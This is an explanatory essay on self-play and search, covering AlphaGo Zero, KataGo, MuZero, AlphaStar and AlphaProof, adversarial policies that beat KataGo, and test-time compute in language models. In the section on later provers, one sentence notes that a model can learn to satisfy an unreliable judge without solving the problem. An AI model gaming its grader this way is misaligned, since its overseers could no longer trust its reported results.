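According to a footnote in the preprint by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero ultimately trained for 100 times as long, an effort that AlphaZero did not repeat. The baseline is the eight hours AlphaZero took to overtake AlphaGo Lee, since the footnote follows that figure and 100 times eight hours is about 33 days, close to AlphaGo Zero's 40. The gap in training steps is much smaller, with 3.1 million for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run and 700,000 for AlphaZero's full run.

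### Counting the network evaluations

Network evaluations are a better measure of computing than hours, because they depend much less on the number of chips. AlphaGo Zero's search runs 1,600 simulations per move, and each simulation runs the network about once, so the total is roughly the number of games times the moves per game times 1,600.

Silver and colleagues do not report an average game length, but 200 moves is a reasonable assumption. Data from KataGo, a later Go program, imply about 230 moves per game, and resigning lost games would make AlphaGo Zero's games shorter. At 200 moves per game, the three-day run contained 980 million moves and about 1.6 trillion network evaluations (1.8 trillion at 230 moves). The 40-day run comes to about 9 trillion evaluations of a network twice as deep, or around 12 times the computation of the three-day run.

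The paper gives the hardware that trained the network, 64 graphics processors (GPUs), but not the hardware that played the games. At 0.4 seconds of thinking time per move, one machine playing all 980 million moves in sequence would have needed about 12 years, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 searches at once to finish in three days.

The same calculation can be made for AlphaZero, which played 21 million games in 34 hours in the preprint's Go run, with 800 simulations per move. If both programs produced games at a steady rate and of equal length, each had used about 0.8 trillion evaluations when it overtook AlphaGo Lee, AlphaZero after eight hours and AlphaGo Zero after 36. On these figures, AlphaZero got there sooner only because DeepMind gave it more computing power per hour. The amount of computing the method needs is not fixed, however, since the journal's Go run took almost four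 times as much chip time as the preprint's to reach the same point.

### How strength grows with compute: the evidence from Hex

Training a Go program takes too much computing to repeat hundreds of times, and nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play. Hex, the connection game in the expert iteration experiments, has neither problem on small boards. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at a rating of zero and measure how far each player fell short. The training took about 500 GPU-hours, and the fastest player on the 9×9 board reached near-perfect play in just under three hours on one graphics card.

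Each player's strength followed an S-shaped curve, staying at the level of random play for a while, then climbing steadily and levelling off. The best players at each amount of compute formed a curve of the same shape on every board. During the climb, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

The compute needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, it grew by a factor of nearly 120,000. Curves fitted to the small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes. It is less certain how fast the compute needed to start improving on random play grows. Jones reports fourfold growth per step, but the coefficients of the fitted curve imply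 about twofold.

A learning curve flattens when plotted against hours because each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. On fixed hardware, a program gains as much between the first hour and the tenth as between the tenth and the hundredth. Hex programs gained about 150 points per doubling of compute, about half the rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero, but the games and networks differ too much for the comparison to mean much. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago and credits the result to Neumann and Gros.

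The levelling off at the end could mean that the program had reached perfect play or the limit of what a network its size could learn. In Hex, the best players stopped improving because they had reached perfect play, while smaller networks levelled off earlier, below that point. Perfect play is unknown for Go, so a flat curve alone can't show which limit the program has reached.

Jones had expected that strength might jump at some point, which could mean that the network had discovered a key idea, but no jump appeared. The two-thirds win rate also fits a simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that Hex players may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to their compute, but says the fit could be a coincidence.

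Jones also measured how far training compute can substitute for search during play. On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times as much compute could search about 15 times less, for example 20 positions per move instead of 300, and keep the same strength. This trade-off continues until the player evaluates a single position and doesn't search at all.

This surprised Jones, who had expected search during play to take much less computing than training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across every position that may come up. But training is done once and search is repeated at every move, so extra training becomes more worthwhile the more a program plays.

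### KataGo: the same loop at a fiftieth of the cost

Better methods can also reduce the compute needed. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, which starts from random play and learns through the same cycle of search and training. Wu compared it mainly with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same model, or 1.4 GPU-years. In a 400-game match where each program used 1,600 simulations per move, KataGo won 239 games.

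One of Wu's methods deals with a conflict in the original design. The policy learns best from long searches, because a short search rarely departs from what the network already proposes. But longer searches mean fewer finished games, and the value learns best from many games because each gives only one result. AlphaGo Zero used the same search length throughout. KataGo instead runs a long search of 600 to 1,000 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and a short one of 100 to 200 on the rest. It finishes more games this way and trains only on the positions that received a long search.

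Another method is to give the network more detailed feedback than who won. KataGo also learns to predict the winning margin and who will own each point at the end of the game. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, its ownership predictions will be wrong in that corner, while the final result alone wouldn't show where the mistake was.

Wu tested each method by training for about two days without it and measuring how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

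| Method | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times as long |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forced exploration, removed again from the training targets | 1.25 times |

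Multiplied, the factors give about a ninefold reduction in computing. Wu suspects this is too low, because several methods were still becoming more useful when the short test runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. Go-specific methods account for a factor of about 2.6, and general ones for about 3.6. The Go-specific inputs include information about ladders, which AlphaGo Zero learned only late in training.

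The fiftyfold reduction in computation is relative to ELF OpenGo, and it depends on Wu's estimate of how much network computation each program used. Comparing with DeepMind's own runs is harder because the figures for AlphaZero's training time differ. Wu puts its Go training at 41 TPU-years, equivalent to 5,000 chips running for three days, but the 13 days given in the journal paper would come to 178 TPU-years. Either figure is far more than a program needs to learn Go at a superhuman level.

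### QZero: self-play without search

KataGo reduced the computation needed for search, and QZero removed search from training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, January 2026) describes QZero, which uses a single network to estimate the value of every possible move. In self-play, the program chooses moves at random, with better-rated moves more likely. Training then corrects each estimate using the network's estimates for the position that followed, so wins and losses gradually influence the estimates for earlier positions.

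This makes the start of training difficult, because an untrained network's estimates contain nothing to learn from. In three attempts, the network ended up giving the same value to every move. Liu and Wang then began each attempt by training on the results of finished games, and all three further attempts succeeded.

QZero trained for five months on seven consumer graphics cards. It used one card to play games and six to train the network, whereas AlphaZero used nearly all its chips to play games. Liu and Wang describe the result as comparable to AlphaGo, but they are comparing networks that play without search. QZero settled at 5 dan on an online Go platform, which they convert to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. AlphaGo's network alone was rated about 2,200, and AlphaGo Zero's 3,055. AlphaGo Fan with search was rated 3,144, more than 1,000 points above QZero, and top professionals are rated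 about 3,600 to 3,800.

Liu and Wang spent the first two of the five months adjusting settings, and QZero was still improving steadily when they tested it. They did not measure how strong it would be with search added during play.

### Search, iteration and raw compute

AlphaGo Zero's training took days instead of years because DeepMind had enough computing power to run many searches in parallel. It could do this because self-play games don't depend on one another. A single machine playing each game at the same pace would have needed more than a decade for the first run.

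Iterations can't be spread across machines in this way, because each generation of games needs the network trained on the previous generation's games. More hardware can only shorten each iteration. AlphaGo Zero completed nearly 100 iterations in the 36 hours before it overtook AlphaGo Lee, because it had enough chips to play each iteration's 25,000 games in about 22 minutes.

The contribution of search is harder to isolate. QZero reached strong amateur level by learning from game results alone, without search in training. KataGo reached superhuman strength with 1.4 GPU-years, while QZero remained far below that after about 2.9 GPU-years on a different card. This suggests that search makes better use of compute, as does the earlier Hex experiment in which search-based expert iteration learned faster than REINFORCE. But KataGo also had Wu's other improvements and searched during play, and QZero's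 total includes months of adjustment.

Liu and Wang leave open whether learning or search makes better use of compute. Answering that would require training two programs with the same network, hardware and amount of tuning, one with search and one without, then testing each with and without search during play.

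## Which features of Go the method depended on

More chips could speed up AlphaGo Zero's cycle because a computer can simulate Go exactly and play as many games as the computing budget allows. Few tasks are like that, so it matters which properties of Go the method needed. Silver and colleagues listed everything AlphaGo Zero knew about Go before its first game, which an engineer would have to replace to teach it a different game.

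### What DeepMind built in

The method depended first on the rules of Go. The search used them to simulate moves and exclude illegal ones, and they determined the winner of each self-play game. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero no guidance on choosing among legal moves. All previous Go programs excluded moves that filled in their own *eyes*, the enclosed points that keep a group of stones alive, because such moves are almost always blunders. AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid them.

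DeepMind scored self-play games by Tromp-Taylor rules, which require no judgement, but scored tournament games by Chinese rules. This mismatch did not visibly harm AlphaGo Zero, though a similar mismatch later caused KataGo to lose many games.

The remaining features help distillation. The network receives the board as a 19×19 image, and Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaZero preprint why Go suits a convolutional network. The rules are the same everywhere on the board and captures depend on adjacent points, so what a convolutional layer learns about capturing in one corner applies in the others. DeepMind also used the board's symmetries. It trained the network on each position in all eight orientations, and during search it evaluated each leaf in a random orientation, which averaged out some of the network's errors.

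AlphaZero showed that the method didn't need all of these features. It dropped the symmetries and used almost identical search settings for Go, chess and shogi, whereas DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's settings on Go. It still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero. Chess and shogi also fit the network less well. A pawn moves in only one direction, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and games can end in a draw. The network's output covers 4,672 encoded moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi, compared with 362 in Go. AlphaZero still beat the leading program in each game. All three games are played on grids, however, so these results don't show how well the method would work without one.

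### Conditions missing from the list

The search relies on both players seeing the whole board. Each simulation starts from the exact current position, and the network can give any later position a single value, however the players reached it. If the program could see only part of the board, it would have to guess the position to search from. Go players also never need to hide their intentions by moving at random. With hidden information, the best strategy might require random moves, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat.

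Every game of Go also ends. Two consecutive passes end a game, and DeepMind stopped any game that reached 722 moves and scored the board as it stood. Each self-play game therefore produced a result for training the network's value prediction.

In self-play the opponent is always as strong as the learner, since both sides use the same network. Each game has a winner and a loser at every skill level, so the results always contain something to learn from. A beginner who played only professionals would lose every game, and those losses wouldn't show which moves were better. The result of an even contest carries one bit of information, while the result of a contest that the learner wins one time in a hundred carries about 0.08 bits.

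Mistakes used up only computer time. AlphaGo Zero deliberately played some bad moves in order to explore, and it could lose millions of games without damaging anything or bothering anyone.

Finally, every game starts from the same empty board, and the program can reach every other position by playing, so nobody has to supply it with problems.

### Learning the rules: MuZero

MuZero tests whether the search needs exact rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) replaces the simulator inside AlphaZero's search with three learned functions. The function h turns recent board positions or video game frames into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state and any points scored. The function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities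 and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does for a real position.

To examine a move a and a reply b, the program computes s⁰ from the real board with h, then s¹ = g(s⁰, a) and s² = g(s¹, b), and uses f(s²) to estimate the value of the result. s² need not resemble a Go board. In training, the program applies g to five consecutive moves from a real game and adjusts all three functions until the predicted moves match what the search recommended and the predicted values and points match what happened. The model therefore learns only the parts of the rules that affect planning.

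AlphaZero's search used the rules in three ways, and MuZero replaced all three uses. A learned function, g, predicts the next state. MuZero rules out illegal moves only in the actual game position, and deeper in the tree it relies on the network having learned not to propose them. The search does not treat finished games specially and can continue past the end, where the network learns to keep predicting the final result.

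In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although it used a smaller network for each evaluation, with 16 residual blocks instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and its learned model still matched the exact simulator when they gave both programs ten seconds.

On 57 Atari video games, MuZero beat the previous best program in 42, but search contributed much less than it did in Go. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then stopped rising, and the network did well with a single simulation. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. If so, the accuracy of the model limits how much search can improve on the network, even when more computation is available.

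MuZero still had exact rules outside its search. The real game determined what happened after each move, which moves were legal in the current position, and who won, and 1,000 chips played those games for each board game. So the result shows that a program can learn to predict the consequences of its moves if its predictions are corrected against exact rules a vast number of times, but not that it can learn without those rules. MuZero's model also predicts a single next state for each move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left games with chance events to later work. They did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

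In the Atari experiments, games could last 30 minutes, so the program did not wait for the end to train its value estimate. It added up the points from the next ten steps and used the search's estimate for everything after that. The method therefore does not need a guaranteed end within a fixed number of moves if points arrive along the way. However, it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5% of its weight.

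The opponent was harder to replace. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of correct actions before scoring anything, MuZero scored 0, while the human average was 4,753. It also scored 0 in *Pitfall* and close to 0 in *Venture*. Random play scores nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Venture*, so MuZero probably had no early successes to learn from. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because one side wins even when both play badly.

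MuZero's mistakes in Atari games did no harm. It used 20 billion frames for each game, about ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version that repeatedly searched its old games again with the latest network needed only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was 731% of the human level, compared with 2,041% for the full version. Both scores are well above human level, but a hospital or a power station could not allow even 39 days of unrestricted trial and error.

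### Hidden information: AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*, a video game in which players build armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their units. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it reached the top league with all three factions and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Its training loop also differed from AlphaGo Zero's in almost every part.

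AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, did not use tree search, the amplification step that AlphaGo Zero relied on. A StarCraft II player has around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and doesn't know what the opponent is doing, which leaves no exact position to search from. AlphaStar's network chose its actions directly, and training reinforced choices that led to wins.

AlphaStar also depended on human games. It first learned to imitate nearly a million recorded matches, which alone made it better than most human players. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalised the network for straying too far from the imitation policy and rewarded it for following strategies taken from human games. Vinyals and colleagues found this use of human data critical. Random actions in *StarCraft* almost never produce a working strategy, and a learner that has drifted away from sensible play may not return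 to it.

Ordinary self-play was also a problem in *StarCraft* because strategies can form cycles. An early attack beats a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence beats the early attack, and heavy investment beats the solid defence. A program that trains only against its latest self can keep going round this cycle, beating its previous version each time without getting better overall. DeepMind instead trained a *league*, in which the main players faced a mixture of current and past opponents. Other programs, called exploiters, were trained only to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole, so the main players had to learn to defend themselves.

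StarCraft differs from Go in more ways than hidden information, so AlphaStar can't show that hidden information alone made human data necessary. The program Libratus beat top poker professionals without learning from human games, using a different algorithm designed for hidden cards. Hidden information rules out AlphaGo Zero's particular search, which needs a known position to start from.

### AlphaProof: an exact checker and no opponent

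AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical statements, is the closest test of the method outside games. Like AlphaGo Zero, it had a perfect simulator and referee, but it had no opponent, no single starting position and no fixed list of moves (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

AlphaProof's simulator is Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. A mathematician using Lean sees the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, then types a *tactic*, a short command that carries out one step, and Lean shows what remains. For AlphaProof, the facts and goals are the position and a tactic is a move. An incorrect step fails immediately, and an accepted proof is correct. The engineers had to close some gaps. For example, Lean has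 a placeholder called *sorry* that lets a user skip part of a proof, so AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic that relies on it.

#### The network and the search

AlphaProof's network is a language model with 3 billion parameters. It takes the current goals as text, generates tactics to try, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Each tactic subtracts one point, so the value of a state is minus the expected number of remaining steps, which favours short proofs.

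The search follows AlphaZero's formula, but it can't list every move because a tactic is any piece of text that Lean accepts. Instead, it samples a few tactics from the network, discards those that Lean rejects, and merges those that lead to the same state. If it keeps returning to a state, it samples more tactics there. The search can only try tactics that the network proposes, so the network must propose a useful one at some point.

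Some tactics split a goal into parts. To prove "P and Q", the system has to prove both. If P needs three more steps and Q needs seven, the value is −7, the negative of the longest branch's length, and the search works on the part that looks hardest. This is partly like a Go search on the opponent's turn, which judges a plan by its result against the strongest reply.

AlphaGo Zero searches again after every move, whereas AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and commits to no step until it has a complete proof. It can return to any branch because every step in an attempt can be undone.

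#### The supply of problems

No single starting statement leads to the rest of mathematics, and people have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean.

Experts began by translating about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand. The training set grew to about 70,000 examples, partly through a loop in which the model attempted translations and AlphaProof tried to prove each one equivalent to an expert's version. The finished translator got 60% of 50 Olympiad test problems right on the first attempt, but only a third of those in combinatorics. It produced roughly 80 million statements from about 1 million problems because it translated each problem in several ways.

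Many of these translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a precise statement that is usually true or false. AlphaProof was randomly assigned to prove or disprove each one, so it could train even on mistranslations. The method depends more on having many meaningful problems than on translating the originals faithfully.

A program called the matchmaker chose which statements the system attempted. It favored new statements and those the system solved only some of the time, and gave lower priority to those the system always or never solved. It also allowed more search after failures. Choosing problems at the edge of the system's ability serves the same purpose as an equally strong opponent in self-play.

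#### Learning from successful proofs

Before reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. Like AlphaGo Master, it started from human examples. In the main phase, 90% of its training data came from its own proofs and disproofs and 10% from Mathlib.

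AlphaProof's training targets also differ from AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaProof discards failed attempts and learns to reproduce the tactics in successful proofs, much as a reasoning model trains on its own correct answers. Its search makes success more frequent but doesn't supply a corrected target for each step the way AlphaGo Zero's does.

Distillation still worked. By the end of training, the network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far longer searches. The main phase of training took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days, so supplying the problems took more compute than learning to solve them.

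#### Training at test time

When search alone can't solve a problem, AlphaProof can start a new training run. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these with the same loop until it proves the original. This is like a Go program training for days on positions similar to the one on the board before choosing its move.

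Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
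| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Each tenfold increase in computing in the table added roughly four to six percentage points to the share of problems solved. At the highest setting, the 258 Olympiad problems alone would have taken 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training phase. AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, which may have given AlphaProof less useful practice there, but the subject may also be harder to handle in Lean.

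#### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the organisers of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad released that year's problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each and AlphaProof tried to refute the wrong ones. With up to ten minutes of search per candidate, it eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third.

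AlphaProof then solved the two algebra problems and the number theory problem, which people had translated into Lean, after two to three days of test-time training on each. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, solved by only five human contestants. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave the AlphaProof solutions full marks, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result on 25 July but published the full method only in November 2025.

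#### Later provers

Other teams also used Lean as the checker, but not all of them kept AlphaZero's search. Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaProof with two language models from 2025, Kimina-Prover Preview and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which mix ordinary explanation with formal proof. Kimina-Prover Preview solved 1.6% of the Putnam problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3%, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% on its smallest computing budget. The comparison is uneven because the other teams' budgets are unknown.

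Later in 2025 two systems closed the gap, each solving five of the six problems from that year's Olympiad. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* writes whole proofs, proves useful intermediate results separately, and revises its work using Lean's error messages. It also had help from a separate geometry program. Unlike *Seed-Prover*, Harmonic's *Aristotle* uses a tree-like search over Lean proofs. Both relied on Lean to check their proofs, so the exact checker appears to matter more in formal mathematics than the particular search. Other developers have had success with ordinary written proofs, where the judge is less reliable and a model may learn to satisfy it without solving the problem.

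### The opponents that beat KataGo

The evidence so far concerns tasks unlike Go, but the most serious doubt about self-play comes from Go itself, which meets every condition the method depends on. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that beat KataGo, which uses a more efficient version of AlphaGo Zero's method, including versions of KataGo far stronger than any human.

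"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" trained an attacker with nearly the same loop as KataGo but replaced self-play with games against a fixed copy of KataGo. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent looks for the best reply. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict what KataGo would do, including its mistakes. Training rewarded the attacker for beating this one opponent, whether or not the attacker played Go well.

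An early attacker exploited the scoring rules. It took a corner and scattered a few hopeless stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo evaluated its position as winning and passed, and the attacker also passed, ending the game. Human players would have removed the dead stones, but the Tromp-Taylor rules count the board as it stands, so KataGo lost most of its territory. Some Go players dismissed this as a technicality, and a small change defeated the attack by stopping KataGo from passing too early.

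The next attacker won under any scoring rules. It built a small group inside KataGo's area, let KataGo surround that group with a ring of stones, and then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and the capture decided the game. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Longer search helped, but the attacker still won about 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

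People could also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program. The attack occasionally beat other Go programs that had learned by self-play, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, although the attacker had never trained against them. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero, so nobody outside the company could test it this way.

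An early version of the attacker beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game. AlphaStar's league was meant to prevent this kind of cycle. Silver and colleagues saw no oscillation or forgetting during AlphaGo Zero's training, but they measured progress against other versions of the same program and other players that try to play well. Elo can rise smoothly even if the program has a weakness that none of those opponents tries to find.

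#### How far retraining helped

KataGo's developers changed its training so that self-play games often began from ring-shaped positions, which greatly reduced the original attacker's success. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained a new attacker against the improved program, and the attacker won 91% of its games.

Two more ambitious defences also failed. Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training the defender and a new attacker, a simplified version of the idea behind AlphaStar's league. The final defender resisted the attackers it had met, but another new attacker won most of its games against it. They also trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant points of the board directly instead of building up from local patterns. It had the same weakness, so convolutional layers alone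 can't explain it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

#### What self-play covers

Self-play trains a program on positions from its own games. Two copies of KataGo rarely build rings of stones, since each one's search assumes sensible replies. The training data therefore contained almost no examples of them, and the network's estimates of those positions could stay wrong. Search didn't correct the mistake because it relies on the same estimates unless it reaches the ring's capture. Exploration noise makes the program try individual odd moves, but capturing a ring takes dozens that fit together.

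The loop can become superhuman without approaching perfect play. A Go game can't end in a draw when komi, the compensation White receives for moving second, includes a half point, so perfect play always wins with one of the two colours. A perfect player that alternates colours would therefore never lose more than half its games to anyone, but KataGo lost nearly all its games to an opponent with a strange style. KataGo is strong against ordinary opponents, but that strength depends on their making the sort of moves it would predict.

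This weakness appeared in a game with exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. In a domain with many kinds of starting problems, coverage depends even more on who chooses the problems. The difference between AlphaProof's results in algebra and combinatorics may reflect this.

### Which features were necessary

In the table, "needed" means that every successful system described here either kept the feature or replaced it with something that served the same purpose.

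| Feature of Go | Step that uses it | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules inside the search | Amplification | Replaceable | MuZero learned its own model and matched AlphaZero in Go, but search helped less in Atari |
| Exact result for each attempt | Outcome signal | Needed | MuZero and AlphaStar learned from real game results, AlphaProof from Lean's verdicts |
| List of legal moves | Amplification | Replaceable | MuZero used it only for the current position; AlphaProof sampled tactics and let Lean reject bad ones |
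| Grid and symmetries | Distillation | Helpful | AlphaZero dropped the symmetries and beat AlphaGo Zero; AlphaProof's input is text |
| Perfect information | Amplification | Needed for this search | AlphaStar had no tree search and relied on human games |
| Certain end within 722 moves | Outcome signal | Replaceable | MuZero used its own later estimates in Atari; AlphaProof stopped at a computing limit |
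| Equally strong opponent | Outcome signal | Needed, in some form | AlphaProof's matchmaker chose problems of suitable difficulty; MuZero scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| One starting position that leads to all others | Self-play | Replaceable at a high cost | AlphaProof needed about 80 million translated statements |
| Errors that cost nothing | Exploration | Untested | All these systems practised in software; MuZero used about ten years of play per Atari game |
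| Self-play that covers the whole game | Training data | Absent even in Go | New attackers beat KataGo before and after retraining |

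## Search and longer thinking in language models

Reasoning models need another way to amplify the model's abilities, as tree search does in AlphaGo Zero. Developers have tried letting the model write a longer chain of thought, sampling many answers and either taking a vote or letting a checker choose, growing a tree of reasoning steps, and running several copies in parallel. Any of these can help, but how much depends largely on how the system tells good answers from bad ones.

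### One longer chain of thought

A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for every token, so writing more tokens lets it do more work on a problem. It also reads what it has already written before choosing the next token, so it can reuse an intermediate result, check it against the question, and drop an approach that has failed.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes how longer thinking can arise in training. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct final answers in the required format. The model's answers grew steadily longer, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished model, R1, used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

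When DeepSeek tried this kind of training on smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, the longer answers became repetitive and accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

DeepSeek also compared R1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of thought, on 366 problems from 2024 competitions. R1 solved 61.8% of them using 8,793 tokens on average, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers barely changed its score, even though the 16 answers together used about 11,400 tokens, more than R1. DeepSeek argues that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model can correct its earlier mistakes within a long chain. The two models differ in more than the length of their answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from thinking longer.

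A chain of thought has no separate component for comparing alternatives, like the visit counts in AlphaGo Zero's search. The same network suggests a step, judges it and decides when to stop, so it can follow a wrong path to the end. DeepSeek reports that R1 sometimes does this.

### Sixteen attempts at one question

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and it makes 16 independent attempts. The probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. On average, about three of the 16 are right, but the system still needs a way to identify them.

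Suppose a language model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and makes sixteen independent attempts. If a program can check the answers, as Lean checks proofs, the system returns an attempt that passes, which raises its success rate to 97%. Without a checker, the usual method is a *majority vote*, which returns the most common answer. If 35% of attempts make the same mistake and another 45% scatter over many different wrong answers, the sixteen attempts contain on average 5.6 copies of the mistake and 3.2 of the right answer, so the vote usually returns the mistake.

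| Way of choosing the answer | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 20% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| Checker that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 20% | 69% | 69% |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 20% | 21% | 5% |

The vote gains nothing from 16 attempts and does worse with 64 because the most common answer is wrong, and a larger sample makes that answer more likely to win. A larger sample would help if the right answer were the most common. Accuracy with the imperfect checker stops improving at 69% because the system picks at random among the answers that pass, and the number of wrong answers that pass grows in proportion to the number of right ones.

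The 97% also assumes that the model has a 20% chance on this particular question. A model could average 20% on a test by always solving one question in five and never solving the others, and then repetition would not help. R1 is somewhere between these cases. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, it was right in 79.8% of single attempts, and a majority vote raised that to 86.7%, or 26 problems. In 64 attempts it solved 27 problems (90.0%) at least once and never solved the other three.

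Voting helped a less reliable model much more. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's written reasoning, and voting over 64 attempts raised its AIME score from 55.5% to 83.3%. The same method raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. This may be because voting removes occasional errors but not consistent ones.

Training can also reduce the variety that repeated sampling relies on. *Planning in LLMs* reports that AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network that imitated human experts than with the version refined by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's developers suspected this was because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning favours the single best one. The post describes a similar loss of variety in some language models fine-tuned on human feedback.

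When no exact checker exists, a second language model can check answers instead. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024) generated candidate answers with 32 rounds of tree search, then chose among them by majority vote or by a second model's check. On MATH-500, a set of hard competition problems, using the check instead of the vote raised one small model's accuracy from 38.3% to 42.9% and another's from 48.4% to 48.6%. Elsewhere, the check's benefit ranged from nothing to an increase from 27% to 64%. The search had therefore sometimes found correct answers that majority voting did not select.

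*Parallel agents* are copies of a model that work at the same time, each on its own text. If they all attempt the same question and the system picks one result, the arithmetic is the same as for repeated sampling. If they divide a large task, each copy has less to track and the work finishes sooner, but a mistake in dividing the task affects every part. Copies of one network also tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on training models on the output of older ones, argues that a group of different models is useful partly because its members share fewer blind spots.

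### Why tree search fits text badly

Repeated sampling wastes computation when an attempt goes wrong early, because the model still writes it out to the end. A tree search could drop that attempt after the bad step and use the computation on a better one. It could also supply a training signal for each step instead of one for the whole answer. These advantages made AlphaGo's method an obvious candidate for language, but it was much less effective there than in Go.

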